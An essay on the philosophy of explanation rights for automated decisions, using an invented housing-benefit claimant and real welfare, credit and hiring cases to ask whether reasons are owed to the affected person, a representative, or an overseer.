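# To whom explanations of automated decisions are owed: the affected person, a representative or an overseer

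## Who might be owed an explanation, and what "owed" means

Public bodies and companies use computer systems to decide, or to help staff decide, who gets a loan, a visa, a job interview or a welfare payment. Many people think the organisation owes an explanation when one of these decisions goes against somebody, but they disagree about who should receive it. Some think the affected person must hear the reasons herself. Others would accept a lawyer or a union acting for her, or an auditor, court or regulator that checks the decision in her place. Still others think the explanation is owed mainly to the public.

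What counts as an explanation depends partly on who receives it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar treats explaining something as communicating information that enables a presumed audience to reach a justified understanding of it. He points out that this depends on what the audience wants to do and what it can follow. For example, a statistician checking a council's scoring model for bias needs a different explanation from the council than a tenant who has to pay her rent on Friday.

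### Ana's case

Ana is an invented claimant who rents a flat, works irregular shifts for a catering firm and receives housing benefit, a payment towards rent for people on low incomes. Her council runs every claim through a risk-scoring system, which estimates how likely the claim is to be wrong and stops payment if the score passes a set threshold. Ana's score passes it, and the council writes to say that her benefit has ended but gives no reason.

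Somebody entered one month's pay twice, so Ana's file shows income she never had. She could recognise this error from a payslip. The scoring rule also treats sharp changes in monthly income as a warning sign, so it gives high scores to honest people whose hours vary. Correcting her file would not fix this fault in the system, which is hard to see from any single claim.

Real systems come close to this one. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) describes how the Australian government estimated welfare claimants' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly across the year, and sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal or precarious work. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions, the national welfare ministry, scores housing benefit claims for risk. About 400,000 of two million claimants are rated "high risk", according to figures from the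 civil liberties group Big Brother Watch in The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit*. The department had defended the scheme by citing a pilot in which two-thirds of high-risk claims were being paid at the wrong rate. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports much worse results in use. Unlike Ana's system, which stops the money by itself, the British one leaves the decision to council staff, who review the high-risk claims.

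### What the council could explain

A causal explanation of Ana's case would describe how the duplicate entry raised her recorded income, the apparent jump raised her score, and the score crossed the threshold. A normative explanation would give the reasons in favour of the decision, such as the council's reasons for treating a jump in income as a sign of error and for stopping payment before anyone has checked it. Vredenburgh also recognises intentional explanations, which give the decision-maker's actual reasons, while Lazar counts these as normative. The difference matters little for Ana, since no official considered her claim.

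Explanations also vary in scope. An individual explanation concerns one decision about one person, and here it would reveal the duplicate entry. A system-level justification defends the whole system by explaining what the scoring is for, why its designers chose these warning signs and this threshold, and how the results affect different groups. Here, it would have to address irregular earners. The council could easily correct Ana's file and keep the rule without justifying it, or publish a frank defence of the rule and leave the duplicate entry uncorrected.

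### Who could receive the reasons

The council could give its reasons to Ana, or to the adviser at a local charity who is helping with her claim. It could also give them to an auditor contracted to check the scoring system, a court hearing a challenge, a data protection regulator, or a parliamentary committee examining the benefit system. Several such routes exist in England. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Brent (18 011 545)*, a ruling on a housing benefit complaint, mentions a written statement of reasons, a request for the council to reconsider, an appeal to an independent tribunal and, where the council delays, a complaint to the ombudsman.

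The recipient is whoever gets the explanation, whether or not the council owed it to them. Recipients other than Ana differ in who appointed them and in whether Ana also learns the reasons.

| Role | Who appoints them | Does Ana learn the reasons? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ana, or a service that offers free help | Yes, and the helper makes them usable | An adviser goes through the council's reasons with her and drafts an appeal |
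| Representative | Ana, or someone acting in her interest if she cannot choose | Not necessarily | A lawyer reads the file and negotiates for her |
| Overseer | The law or a contract, without Ana's say | Not necessarily | An auditor tests the scoring system |

One person can fill two of these roles. Vredenburgh gives the example of union representatives, who explain managers' justifications to workers and also bargain on the workers' behalf. In the table's terms, they are helpers while explaining and representatives while bargaining. Ana's lawyer fills both roles if she shows Ana everything in the file.

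Courts and parliaments are harder to classify. A court is an overseer because the judge's mandate comes from the law and Ana cannot instruct or dismiss the judge, even if she brings the case herself and reads the judgment afterwards. A parliament is also an overseer for the purpose of asking who stands in for Ana. It looks more like a representative than a court does, because she can vote for one of its members, but it acts for the whole electorate and may reasonably decide that her claim is not worth its time. In delegated scrutiny, a representative or an overseer examines a decision in place of the person affected.

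### What it means to owe someone an explanation

The council might have a duty to explain without owing the explanation to Ana. Many duties are not owed to any particular person. For example, rich people ought to give some of their money to charity, but they do not owe it to any specific person (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rights*). An employer who holds back wages, by contrast, owes them to the employee. Philosophers call the employer's duty a directed duty. *Directed Duties* (May 2015) defines this as a duty that an agent owes to some party, whom a breach would wrong. Breaking any duty may be wrong, but breaking a directed duty also wrongs somebody, which normally calls for an apology and compensation.

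Several signs identify the person to whom a duty is owed. She can usually waive the duty. She can resent a breach on her own account, while a bystander can only feel indignation on her behalf, a contrast that de Kenessey (2024), in *Two concepts of directed obligation*, takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. She is also the proper person to receive apology and redress, and she has the power to forgive. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* argues that the point of directed duties is to give the wronged person this standing, and with it a form of recognition that comes as close as anything can to repairing the wrong.

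The easiest way to tell who is owed an explanation is to ask who can waive it. Suppose that Ana gets her money back and tells the council that she doesn't want to hear what happened. The council can normally close the matter there if it owed the explanation only to her, but if it owed the explanation to the public, it still has to give one.

The test has exceptions. Most people think that nobody can waive the right not to be enslaved, and that infants have rights although they cannot waive anything. These exceptions are part of an old dispute between will theorists and interest theorists, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as close to deadlock. Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty, so the explanation is owed to whoever can release the council from the duty to give it. Interest theorists hold that a right serves its holder's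 interests, so it is owed to the person whose interests justify that duty. Ana plausibly qualifies under both theories if the reason for explaining is to let her defend her claim. The two theories could lead to different conclusions about a claimant with severe dementia, who has a great deal at stake but cannot release anyone from a duty.

De Kenessey adds that someone who breaks a promise owes the other person an account of why, and perhaps some compensation, even if breaking it was right. His example is a parent who promised a colleague comments by Friday but spent Friday at the hospital with a sick child. The colleague has no cause for resentment, but the parent still owes an explanation. He concludes that "owing" covers two relations. In one, a person's right gives others a strong reason to act, which stronger reasons can override. In the other, she can fittingly demand the act and resent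 its omission, but only if the act was what they ought to have done all things considered. An organisation with a good reason not to explain a decision might therefore give no cause for resentment but still need to make amends.

If Ana's right to her benefit resembles a right under a promise, a council that wrongly stops it owes her an explanation because it failed to pay, whether a computer or a clerk was at fault. But this argument covers only people who were entitled to the money. A general duty to explain automated decisions would also have to cover claimants whose benefit the council was right to stop.

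### Owed to one person, delivered to another

Even if the council clearly owes the explanation to Ana, who should receive it and who will benefit from it are still open questions. In ordinary life, the person who is owed something, the person who receives it and the person who benefits are often different people.

If a lender authorises an agent to collect a debt, for example, the borrower's payment to the agent is complete whatever then happens to the money, according to Chest of Books' *Payment To Agent Of Creditor*, an extract from a treatise on contract law. The agent's authority can be implied. In *American Life Ins. Co. of Detroit, Mich. v. Brian* (1929), the Supreme Court of New Mexico found that the evidence showed an implied agency to receive the principal and interest on a mortgage, and that payment to the agent discharged the debt.

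A trustee, who manages property for other people, is closer to the council because the trustee owes information. Florida Statutes' *Duty to inform and account* (2023) generally requires the trustee of an irrevocable trust to send accounts to each qualified beneficiary at least once a year. A beneficiary may waive this duty in writing and may later withdraw the waiver for future periods, and the state's rules on representation apply to her rights. While the person who set up the trust can still revoke it, however, the trustee owes the duty to inform only to that person, so the people in line for the property have an interest in the accounts but no claim to them yet.

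In medicine, the person with a right to information may be unable to use it. According to *Personal Representatives*, guidance on medical privacy from the US health department (HHS), the legal guardian of an adult who lacks mental capacity "stands in the shoes of the individual". The guardian receives the records and exercises rights that still belong to the patient. As a check on the guardian, a doctor may refuse to recognize them as the patient's representative if the doctor reasonably believes that doing so could endanger the patient.

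The person who benefits from something may not be the person entitled to it in other cases too. A woman has a strong interest in the lottery paying out on her husband's winning ticket, but she has no right that it pay him. Parents may have a right to child benefit even though only the children's interests could justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both examples, along with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that a journalist's right to protect sources is based on the public's interest in independent media. By the same reasoning, the council could owe Ana an explanation for the sake of everyone else.

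All of these patterns could occur in Ana's case. The council might owe the explanation to Ana but deliver it to her lawyer, who notices how the rule affects irregular earners and so helps thousands of people who never complained. Or it might owe the public an account of its scoring and meet part of that duty by writing to Ana. Knowing whether Ana benefited, or who received the letter, is therefore not enough to tell whether the council did its duty to her. The comparison with debt may not fully hold, though. A lender has her money back once an honest agent has banked it for her, but Ana understands no more after her lawyer reads the file unless the lawyer tells her what it says. Whether that matters depends on why the council had to explain.

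### Why explain at all

Four moral grounds for giving explanations recur in the debate. Explanations let somebody find and correct mistakes. They also give people what they need for self-advocacy, which in Vredenburgh's account means representing their interests to decision-makers, planning around the rules and contesting errors. Giving an explanation shows respect by acknowledging that the decision-maker must answer to the affected person. Finally, explanations support public legitimacy, which is Lazar's concern, by letting citizens judge whether those with power over them are using it properly.

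A London case shows that these grounds for an explanation can remain after the money is repaid. In 2021 Wandsworth Council ended the housing benefit of a mother of three, whom The Independent calls Maya. The stated reason was that she had failed to provide information, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination*. Rent arrears of more than £20,000 built up, and the council went to court to evict her. After three years her lawyers threatened a judicial review, a High Court challenge to the lawfulness of the decision. The council conceded within two days. It paid £19,281.06 in backdated benefit and blamed an "administrative error". Her lawyers suspected that the ministry's algorithm had marked her as high risk, but the ministry replied that it lacked the information to verify whether the algorithm had profiled her. Maya still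 did not know after the repayment whether a risk score had played any part.

Suppose instead that an auditor finds the duplicate entry and the flaw in the rule within a week, and the council corrects both and pays Ana everything it owes her. Nobody tells her why the payments stopped or restarted. The council has reached the right decision, and someone competent has checked it. Is anything still missing on any of the four grounds?

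## The view that the affected person must be told

Some philosophers would say that a council that stops somebody's benefit must give that person its reasons, and that explaining itself to anybody else is no substitute. On this view, the council still owes Ana an explanation, even though the auditor has caught the errors and she has her money.

Defenders of the view have to show that the council owes Ana its reasons, and that giving them to someone else would not meet that obligation. Most of the difficulty is in showing the second. Moral philosophers have written a great deal about what it is to owe something to a person, but much less about how it has to reach her.

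### Claims that belong to one person

Stephen Darwall, a philosopher at Yale, calls directed duties "bipolar" because they join two parties. In *Bipolar Obligation* (2013), he separates two kinds of authority to hold people to their duties. Any member of the moral community has what he calls representative authority to hold a wrongdoer accountable. The person wronged also has an individual authority, which includes the powers to waive, complain and forgive, and she decides whether to use it. Darwall sees the same division in law. The victim of a civil wrong decides whether to sue, whereas the public's representatives decide whether to bring a criminal case, whatever the victim would prefer.

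An auditor who finds the duplicate entry in Ana's file is more like the prosecutor. The auditor can criticise the council and press it to change its system, but cannot forgive it for what it did to Ana or excuse it from putting things right.

Darwall calls such claims second-personal, because people make them by addressing somebody. *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* contrasts complaint with blame. A newspaper reader can silently blame a wrongdoer, but a complaint has to be made to someone. If Ana has never heard of a duplicate entry, she can hardly complain about it, forgive it or decide that it is too small to bother with. Probably the best argument from Darwall's account for telling her personally is that the powers he describes are hers to use as she likes, and she cannot use them over a wrong she doesn't know about. But Darwall is not writing about explanations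 here, and the argument supports telling her only what she needs to know to use those powers. A two-line letter admitting the duplicate entry might be enough for that error, but to complain about the scoring rule, she would have to learn how it treats people with irregular pay.

R. Jay Wallace, of the University of California, Berkeley, holds that interpersonal morality consists entirely of duties owed to particular people and the matching claims those people have. Summarising his book *The Moral Nexus* in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he says that we owe it to strangers on the pavement not to block their way, although we have promised them nothing. On this view, the council could owe something to Ana, or to claimants it has never met, without a contract or promise. Wallace starts from the assumption that nobody matters more than anybody else. Notre Dame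 Philosophical Reviews' *The Moral Nexus* describes moral reasoning, on his account, as working out how to act if we are to relate to one another as moral equals.

Respecting claims of this kind is not simply a matter of satisfying as many as possible. Wallace says it is wrong to break your promise even if doing so would lead to fewer broken promises overall. So if Ana has a claim to the council's reasons, the council cannot answer it by pointing to an audit that corrected thousands of other files. A strong enough reason, such as a real need for secrecy, might still outweigh her claim.

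But all this concerns who holds a claim, and one of Wallace's examples suggests that the holder need not be told anything. He thinks we owe it to future people not to leave them an uninhabitable planet, yet nobody can explain anything to them now. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023), drawing on the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, instead treats every moral duty as reciprocal, with the person with the right and the person with the duty communicating their positions to each other. If that were so, owing Ana anything at all would require the council to communicate with her. This is hard to believe of duties in general. A driver owes it to a cyclist not to hit her, and can fulfil that duty without saying anything to her.

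The political philosopher Rainer Forst argues in *The Right to Justification* that the basic right is the right to justification. On his view, people should not have to live under rules or institutions that nobody could justify to them with reciprocal and general reasons. Reciprocity means that nobody may claim what he denies to others, or assume that they share his interests and values. Generality means that no affected person's objections may be left out. Forst wants people to be able to demand and challenge justifications, not just do well under arrangements that others have judged good for them. An auditor who decides alone what irregular earners would accept comes close to assuming that they share the auditor's interests and values, which Forst rules out. But his right applies above all to rules and social institutions, and people can exercise it together through politics, so it supports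 giving irregular earners a say over the scoring rule more clearly than it supports sending Ana a letter about her payslip.

### Paying a debt and making an apology

A borrower can repay a lender by paying the lender's authorised agent, but a wrongdoer cannot apologise to a victim by apologising to her agent. If a victim finds an admission of guilt and sincere regret in the wrongdoer's diary, Darwall says, she has not found an apology, because an apology is addressed to someone who can accept it or not. Likewise, if the council told only its auditor how sorry it was, Ana would not have received an apology.

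Dishaw (2024), in *Moral Understanding Between You and Me*, argues that giving someone reasons is more like apologising than like paying. If a mutual friend returns the book you lent me, I have nothing left to do. But if I pull out of our camping trip and the same friend explains my other commitments and my fear of bears, you may be glad to know, but you can still reasonably expect to hear it from me. I can't leave it to a moral expert to justify me to you, the way I can leave my taxes to a tax expert. Dishaw concludes that justifying yourself aims at a shared moral understanding as well as delivering information. In such an understanding, both people grasp the reasons and openly acknowledge that they see them the same way.

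One person also can't understand something on someone else's behalf. In another of Dishaw's examples, a man accepts on a friend's word that it was wrong to make Madagascar pay its foreign debt, but he can't see why, since the country had borrowed the money. He has learned something true without understanding it. Ana would be in much the same position if her lawyer read the whole file and told her only that the council's reasons were sound.

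The camping example is about who gives the reasons, but the dispute in Ana's case is over who may receive them. In a version closer to Ana's case, the friend who was let down is too annoyed to talk and asks her sister to hear the excuse. The person who cancelled explains himself fully to the sister. His friend can't fairly complain that he spoke to the wrong person, since she chose her sister for this. But the two friends won't share an understanding until she hears what he said and has a chance to reply.

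It therefore matters whether Ana chose the recipient. Darwall writes that only the right holder, "or perhaps those who are authorized to act on her ...", can waive a claim or hold the other party personally accountable. A lawyer Ana instructs can demand the reasons, complain in her name and settle the dispute. She can ask to see the file whenever she likes, but if she prefers to leave it with him, the council has not wronged her by dealing with him. An auditor, however competent, has no such authority from her, and she may not even know about the audit. Appointing a lawyer can leave Ana with no complaint against the council, but it does not give her his understanding of the decision.

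The answer also depends on which reasons the council has to give. The duplicate entry is a plain fact. Like the borrowed book, it is just as useful to Ana if someone else, such as a charity adviser, passes it on. A defence of the scoring rule should come from the council itself, because the council chose the rule and ought to stand behind it. The case for telling Ana in person is strongest where the council has wronged her and owes her an apology, since it cannot apologise properly without saying what it did.

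The council does not owe an apology to claimants whose benefit it was right to stop. Dishaw suggests several possible grounds for owing someone a justification, without trying to settle the question. They include permissibly infringing someone's rights, holding a position of power, and being challenged by someone with the standing to do so. A council that controls people's rent money has power over all its claimants, so on the second ground it would owe them a justification for correct refusals too.

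An obvious objection to treating a council like a friend who cancelled a trip is that a council acts only through staff, contractors and standard letters, and may decide thousands of claims a year. Few of those letters lead to the kind of open exchange that Dishaw describes, so by that standard most organisations that do send reasons to the affected person also fall short. A defender can reply that people owe each other an attempt at shared understanding, which may fail. An organisation makes a fair attempt when it sends the person a clear letter with the name of an official who will answer questions, but makes none when it reports only to an auditor.

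### Justifiable to her, or justified to her

Much of this debate draws on T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which offers a test that seems not to require Ana's presence. As Vandieken (2022) summarises it, we should act only on reasons that others cannot reasonably reject, and doing so maintains a relation of mutual recognition with them. A decision can pass this test, and so be justifiable to Ana, even if nobody has explained it to anyone or justified it to her.

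If justifiability is enough, a good auditor could certify it. The auditor would ask how much the scoring rule harms honest people who work irregular shifts, and how much alternatives, such as checking each high score before stopping payment, would burden taxpayers and other claimants. A rule that cuts off rent money before anybody has looked at the file would probably fail, while a gentler rule might pass. The auditor could reach either verdict without writing to any claimant.

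Dishaw accepts that people must act justifiably but denies that this is always enough. Like de Kenessey's parent at the hospital, someone who justifiably breaks a promise still owes an account of it. The example is persuasive, but part of its force comes from the promise. It is less clear that a lender owes an account to a stranger who applied for a loan and plainly did not qualify.

Defenders can also say that the auditor may misjudge a rule, because somebody on a steady salary may not realise what a fortnight without rent money does to a household. This is a good reason to ask claimants before approving a rule. But it treats them as a source of evidence, which a council could collect from a sample of irregular earners without explaining Ana's case to her.

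Scanlon first held that we have reason to justify our conduct to others because we want to be able to, and later because relations of mutual respect are valuable. Darwall (2006), in *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, objects that both are reasons of the wrong kind. They may show that justifying ourselves is worthwhile, but only an authority to make claims could explain why anybody can demand it of us. If he is right, the auditor's certificate would show that the council's reasons were good without answering Ana's demand.

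A critic can grant all of this and reply that perhaps Ana has the authority to demand fair treatment and the money the law allows her, but not an explanation of either. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right, because it would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a worse way of getting what matters. Darwall's framework does not refute them, because it describes the standing of someone who has a claim, and the dispute is over whether Ana has a claim to reasons.

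### Considering someone without telling her

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about. These duties concern how the decision is made, and are partly epistemic and partly practical. Roughly, the decision-maker must have good enough grounds for what it believes about the person and must give the relevant facts their proper weight. Opaque systems make this difficult, because officials who cannot tell what produced a score cannot tell whether it reflects anything that ought to count against the person. Grant, Behrends and Basl treat this as a weighty reason against using such systems for serious decisions, such as those about loans and parole.

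A duty like this would run to Ana, and not just to the public, because her home depends on the decision and a careless official would be overlooking her circumstances. If the official stopped her benefit without reading the file and happened to be right, she could still object that nobody had taken her case seriously.

But it seems the council could meet the duty without explaining anything to Ana. If an official sees the jump in her recorded income, compares it with her payslips, finds the duplicate entry and lets the payments continue, she has had all the consideration she could ask for, even if she never hears about it. The council could also give her an explanation without any consideration, for example by writing to her promptly and accurately to say that her score crossed the threshold, although no human has looked at her claim.

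The duty does require somebody at the council to understand the scoring well enough to judge whether to rely on it. The official who uses the system therefore needs an explanation of it most. Ana's need is less direct. The official may have to ask her about her shifts before deciding, and she can answer properly only if she knows what the council suspects. She may also want to know afterwards whether anybody considered her case, but an auditor could check this by reading the official's notes. Duties of consideration are therefore awkward for the view that she must be told, because they are clearly owed to her but the council can do most of what they require without involving her.

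### What agency and trust require

Other philosophers start from what people need to run their own lives. They hold that someone has a right to an explanation when a decision substantially affects her deliberative agency, meaning her ability to form judgements and plans for reasons of her own and to act on them. People need knowledge to exercise this ability. A patient who doesn't know her chances of recovery can't make an informed choice about surgery, and Ana can't decide whether to appeal, borrow or look for steadier work if she doesn't know why her money stopped.

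These philosophers add two conditions that a gap in a person's knowledge must meet to wrong her. The missing knowledge must matter to her central aims or way of life, which excludes things like an unexpected roadblock. Some other person or organisation must also be responsible for her lack of it, or be the one she can properly turn to for it. Both conditions can be met without a computer. A patient whose impatient doctor announces a serious diagnosis and refuses to explain it is wronged in the same way as someone given an unexplained score. A page of technical detail that Ana can't follow would not help her, because she needs reasons she can assess and perhaps contest.

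On this argument, the explanation should fairly clearly go to the person who has to make the plans, because she needs the knowledge. An explanation that reaches only an auditor does nothing for her agency. Who does the explaining matters much less. Ana can plan just as well with reasons from a charity adviser as with reasons from the council, and the argument's defenders stress that people often deliberate better with help from someone who has their interests at heart. Dishaw, by contrast, holds that the council must give its reasons itself.

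The argument weakens once Ana has no decision left to make. If an auditor restores her benefit within a week, she hardly needs the reasons to plan her month. Defenders can answer that people also have an interest in understanding what happens to them. A kind lie can wrong somebody even if it changes nothing she does, because it gives her a false picture of her own situation. Silence can have a similar effect, though it is not quite a lie. A claimant who knows only that her money vanished and came back might reasonably conclude that she had filled in a form wrongly. It is hard to say how much weight this interest carries when no practical choice depends on it, and here the agency argument starts to rely on the ground of respect.

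In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge of Carnegie Mellon University base their argument on trust, chiefly between companies and the people whose data they use. They begin with informed consent. A company that uses machine learning cannot say beforehand everything it will do with someone's data, because the system changes as new data come in. People who agree to its terms are therefore partly trusting it to behave well in situations that neither side can foresee. Kim and Routledge argue that a company shows it deserves this trust by being ready to explain itself afterwards.

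They derive two rights from this. The first is the right of anyone the company has harmed or wronged to a remedial explanation. Their example is Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple Card in 2019. Her husband received a credit limit twenty times hers, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. She could not learn from that answer who should correct the decision or what needed correcting. Kim and Routledge add that money alone does not repair a wrong, because the victim should also receive a genuine apology, which includes an explanation.

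The right to an updating explanation is wider and does not depend on harm. It belongs to people whose behaviour the company has influenced, for example with targeted advertising, and even to those who have only supplied data that the company uses for other people. The argument is that the explanation is owed to whoever trusts the company, because trust should change with the evidence and people need to hear from time to time what the company has done so that they can decide whether to keep trusting it.

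Kim and Routledge would also let a trusted third party, such as the government, demand explanations, as a further assurance on top of the individual's right. They compare this with the US Food and Drug Administration, whose approval of a drug reassures patients who consent to take it. But a reader could take the comparison to show that a regulator is enough, since most patients never look at the trial results and trust the drug because the regulator has looked. If trust were all that mattered, a strong regulator might make updating explanations largely unnecessary. The remedial explanation is harder to replace, because it is part of an apology and a regulator cannot accept an apology on Jamie Hansson's behalf.

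The trust argument also applies better to a credit card than to housing benefit. Kim and Routledge concede that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or a decision-maker can justifiably do without it. A council may have legal authority to process Ana's data without her consent. An update is meant to let her withdraw if she no longer trusts the council, but she can't take her claim to another council, and withdrawing it would mean losing her home.

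### People who cannot follow reasons

The arguments so far depend on the affected person being able to understand reasons. Young children often can't, and some adults with severe cognitive impairments never will. If the council's duty is to tell the affected person, it may seem to have no duty to people who can't understand what they are told.

These people can't waive the duty, but it is implausible that the duty is void. Darwall allows for directed duties to very young children, although they owe nothing in return. A child has as much at stake in a mistaken benefit decision as an adult does, and somebody has to know the reasons for the decision in order to protect her.

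A case from the United States shows how much can depend on the person who acts for the decision subject. In July 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted him to move into her flat, so the manager of her building had a company called CoreLogic screen him. Its software reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, details or outcome. Mikhail had no criminal convictions, but the manager turned him down without knowing what the record was supposed to contain. Carmen could have challenged the report on behalf of Mikhail, the decision subject, but she had no details to dispute.

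In such a case the answer depends on why the reasons matter. If their purpose is to correct mistakes and defend the person's interests, the organisation can give them to a parent or guardian, as American medical privacy rules allow with a patient's records. The duty is still owed to Mikhail, and his mother receives the reasons on his behalf. If the aim is for him to understand his own situation, or for the organisation to acknowledge him directly, telling his mother can't achieve it. That part of the duty lapses if he can't understand any explanation and never will. Often, though, the organisation need only wait or give a simpler explanation. A child whom the authorities moved to another home at three can ask why at eighteen, if somebody has kept the file. Many adults who couldn't understand a risk score can understand "we counted your wages twice".

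Critics may argue that if a guardian can receive the reasons for someone who can't understand them, a representative should be able to receive them for anyone. Defenders of personal delivery can reply that a guardian is a fallback for cases where telling the person directly, the preferable option, isn't possible. Similarly, a borrower repays the estate if his lender has died, but that doesn't entitle him to bypass a living lender who is asking for her money.

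### People who do not want reasons

If the council owes its reasons only to Ana, she can waive her right to them. Experiments can show how many people want explanations, but a person who wants one keeps that right whatever the results. An auditor can't waive Ana's right either, even if the auditor thinks she is better off not knowing.

The council can't treat Ana's silence as a waiver either. On Darwall's account, consent is something one person gives to another, and releasing someone from a duty uses the same power. Before Ana can release the council, she has to know that it made a decision about her and that she could have its reasons. So in practice the council has to make her a real offer of an explanation, which she can decline.

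A claimant must also be free to keep her right to reasons. Kim and Routledge cite the legal scholar Margaret Radin's criticism of standard contracts that make customers give up their right to sue. A line in the housing benefit form waiving claimants' right to reasons would be open to the same criticism, since someone who needs the rent paid will sign whatever the form contains.

Even a freely given waiver may cover less than the council would like. Suppose Ana declines an explanation because she assumes a clerk mistyped something. Two years later she reads in a newspaper that the system gives high scores to people with irregular shifts. She can fairly say she never agreed to go without an explanation of that rule, because she thought she was only giving up an explanation of a typing mistake.

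## The view that helpers and representatives can serve the person's right

A claimant who gets the council's reasons may not be able to do much with them. She may not understand the scoring system, and she has to work and pay the rent. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defends a right to explanation that belongs to the affected person, and she addresses this difficulty by giving that person helpers. The question is then how far they may act for her, and whether they can ever receive the reasons in her place.

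### What the right protects

*The Right to Explanation* treats rights as limits on decision-makers' discretion. A limit counts as a right only if it protects an important interest that many people share and that faces a real threat. It must also protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. To establish that the council owes Ana its reasons, Vredenburgh therefore has to show that Ana needs them for something important and that the council can give them without an unreasonable burden.

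The interest she means is informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities she calls representation, accountability and agency. Ana would exercise representation if she told a council consultation what living on uneven pay is like, and accountability if she appealed against a mistake or an unfair decision. She exercises agency when she plans around the rules, perhaps by sending in her payslips early before a busy month.

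According to Vredenburgh, these abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. The officials who make the rules often know little about the lives of the people under them, and those people can't see how the organisation works. Someone who could leave might not need to argue, but Ana can't, and a person who needs credit from a private bank may not be able to either.

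Each ability needs its own kind of explanation. To contest a decision or comment on a rule, Ana needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. Vredenburgh imagines the US communications regulator asking the public, without giving any background, whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally. People could answer yes or no, but few could say how the change would affect them. To plan, Ana needs causal information about claimants in general, such as what they usually have to do to stay below the threshold. Vredenburgh does not require the council to reconstruct how the software arrived at Ana's score in either case.

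This makes the right easier to satisfy, but it may not give Ana what she needs. If she learns that sharp jumps in income raise the score, she might think of checking her payslips, but she won't learn from the rule that somebody entered one month twice. Vredenburgh points out that Australian welfare claimants were able to correct mistaken debts once campaigns had publicised the general method behind them. In Australia, though, the method itself was wrong. Somebody has to check the file to find a typing error.

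### Kyle Behm's test result

One objection to Vredenburgh is that people need only some evidence that things have gone wrong, which is less burdensome to provide than an explanation. She tests this against the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US job discrimination law, alleging that the companies were using the tests to discriminate.

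Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, but a single word of evidence was enough to start a complaint. Vredenburgh replies by imagining people in Behm's position whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would never have complained, because people who aren't experts often can't tell when it is wrong to use a particular test or piece of data.

But perhaps other people in Kyle Behm's position need a lawyer rather than an explanation. Behm's father made progress without an explanation because he knew how to follow up a clue, and a free lawyer might do the same for anyone. Vredenburgh gives a better argument for explanations with her example of employers who check applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant may know that her credit score counted against her without knowing what it was supposed to show. She can't argue that it is a poor guide to trustworthiness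 until somebody tells her that this is why the employer looked at it, and a lawyer could only make an informed guess at the reason.

Even so, Vredenburgh leaves open whether fairness requires employers to explain every rejection. She notes that US discrimination law requires a justification only once there is evidence of a problem, whereas US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal.

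### Free experts and advocates

Vredenburgh then faces a dilemma. Most people can't follow a full and accurate explanation of a complicated system, but a simple one may leave out what they would need to contest the decision. The council could write each claimant an explanation that suits her knowledge and circumstances, but it would have to collect a great deal of information about her and pay somebody to do the writing. Either the claimants or the council would then have grounds to reject the arrangement as too burdensome.

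Vredenburgh would let the council explain its rules in fairly general terms, and would give claimants free experts and advocates who can apply those rules to their cases. The experts are for all claimants, not just those who struggle with forms. She thinks it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to master every institution that affects them, because people have other things to do with their lives. A plumber, for example, does not learn how to deal with officials at work, as a lawyer does.

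Vredenburgh finds a model in the caseworkers who used to help people with welfare claims in Indiana. When the state piloted an automated system, claimants were refused for "failure to cooperate" and did not know what they had done wrong. The state senator Vi Simpson said that claimants could previously ring their caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but "now they don't have anyone to call." A caseworker could both explain the notice and press the claimant's case, the same two roles that Vredenburgh gives to union representatives.

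An expert who sees many cases can also be what she calls a "collecting point", bringing together information that no single person has. Suppose a company hires 30 of every 100 men who apply and 20 of every 100 women. No rejected woman could tell this from her own letter, but an adviser who had heard from enough applicants might. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, which is below the four-fifths that US regulators use as a rough warning of discrimination. In Ana's case, an adviser who had seen thirty stopped claims from caterers and cleaners might suspect that the scoring rule was at fault.

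On this view, the right stays with the affected person. Vredenburgh says that when experts find a troubling pattern, they can explain it to the people it affects, along with the rule that seems to have been broken. In Stanford HAI's interview *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), she suggests that everyone might have a "fiduciary representative" for their data, someone with a duty to act in their interest. But the job she describes is a helper's, answering people who come in confused about what is happening to them.

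It matters who employs the helper. Indiana's caseworkers worked for the welfare system whose decisions they explained, and Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to provide access to experts. An adviser employed by the council will probably tell Ana readily about a missing signature, but he may be slower to tell her that the scoring rule is unfair to people like her, especially if his manager chose it. It would be safer for the council to pay for advice from an independent charity or law centre.

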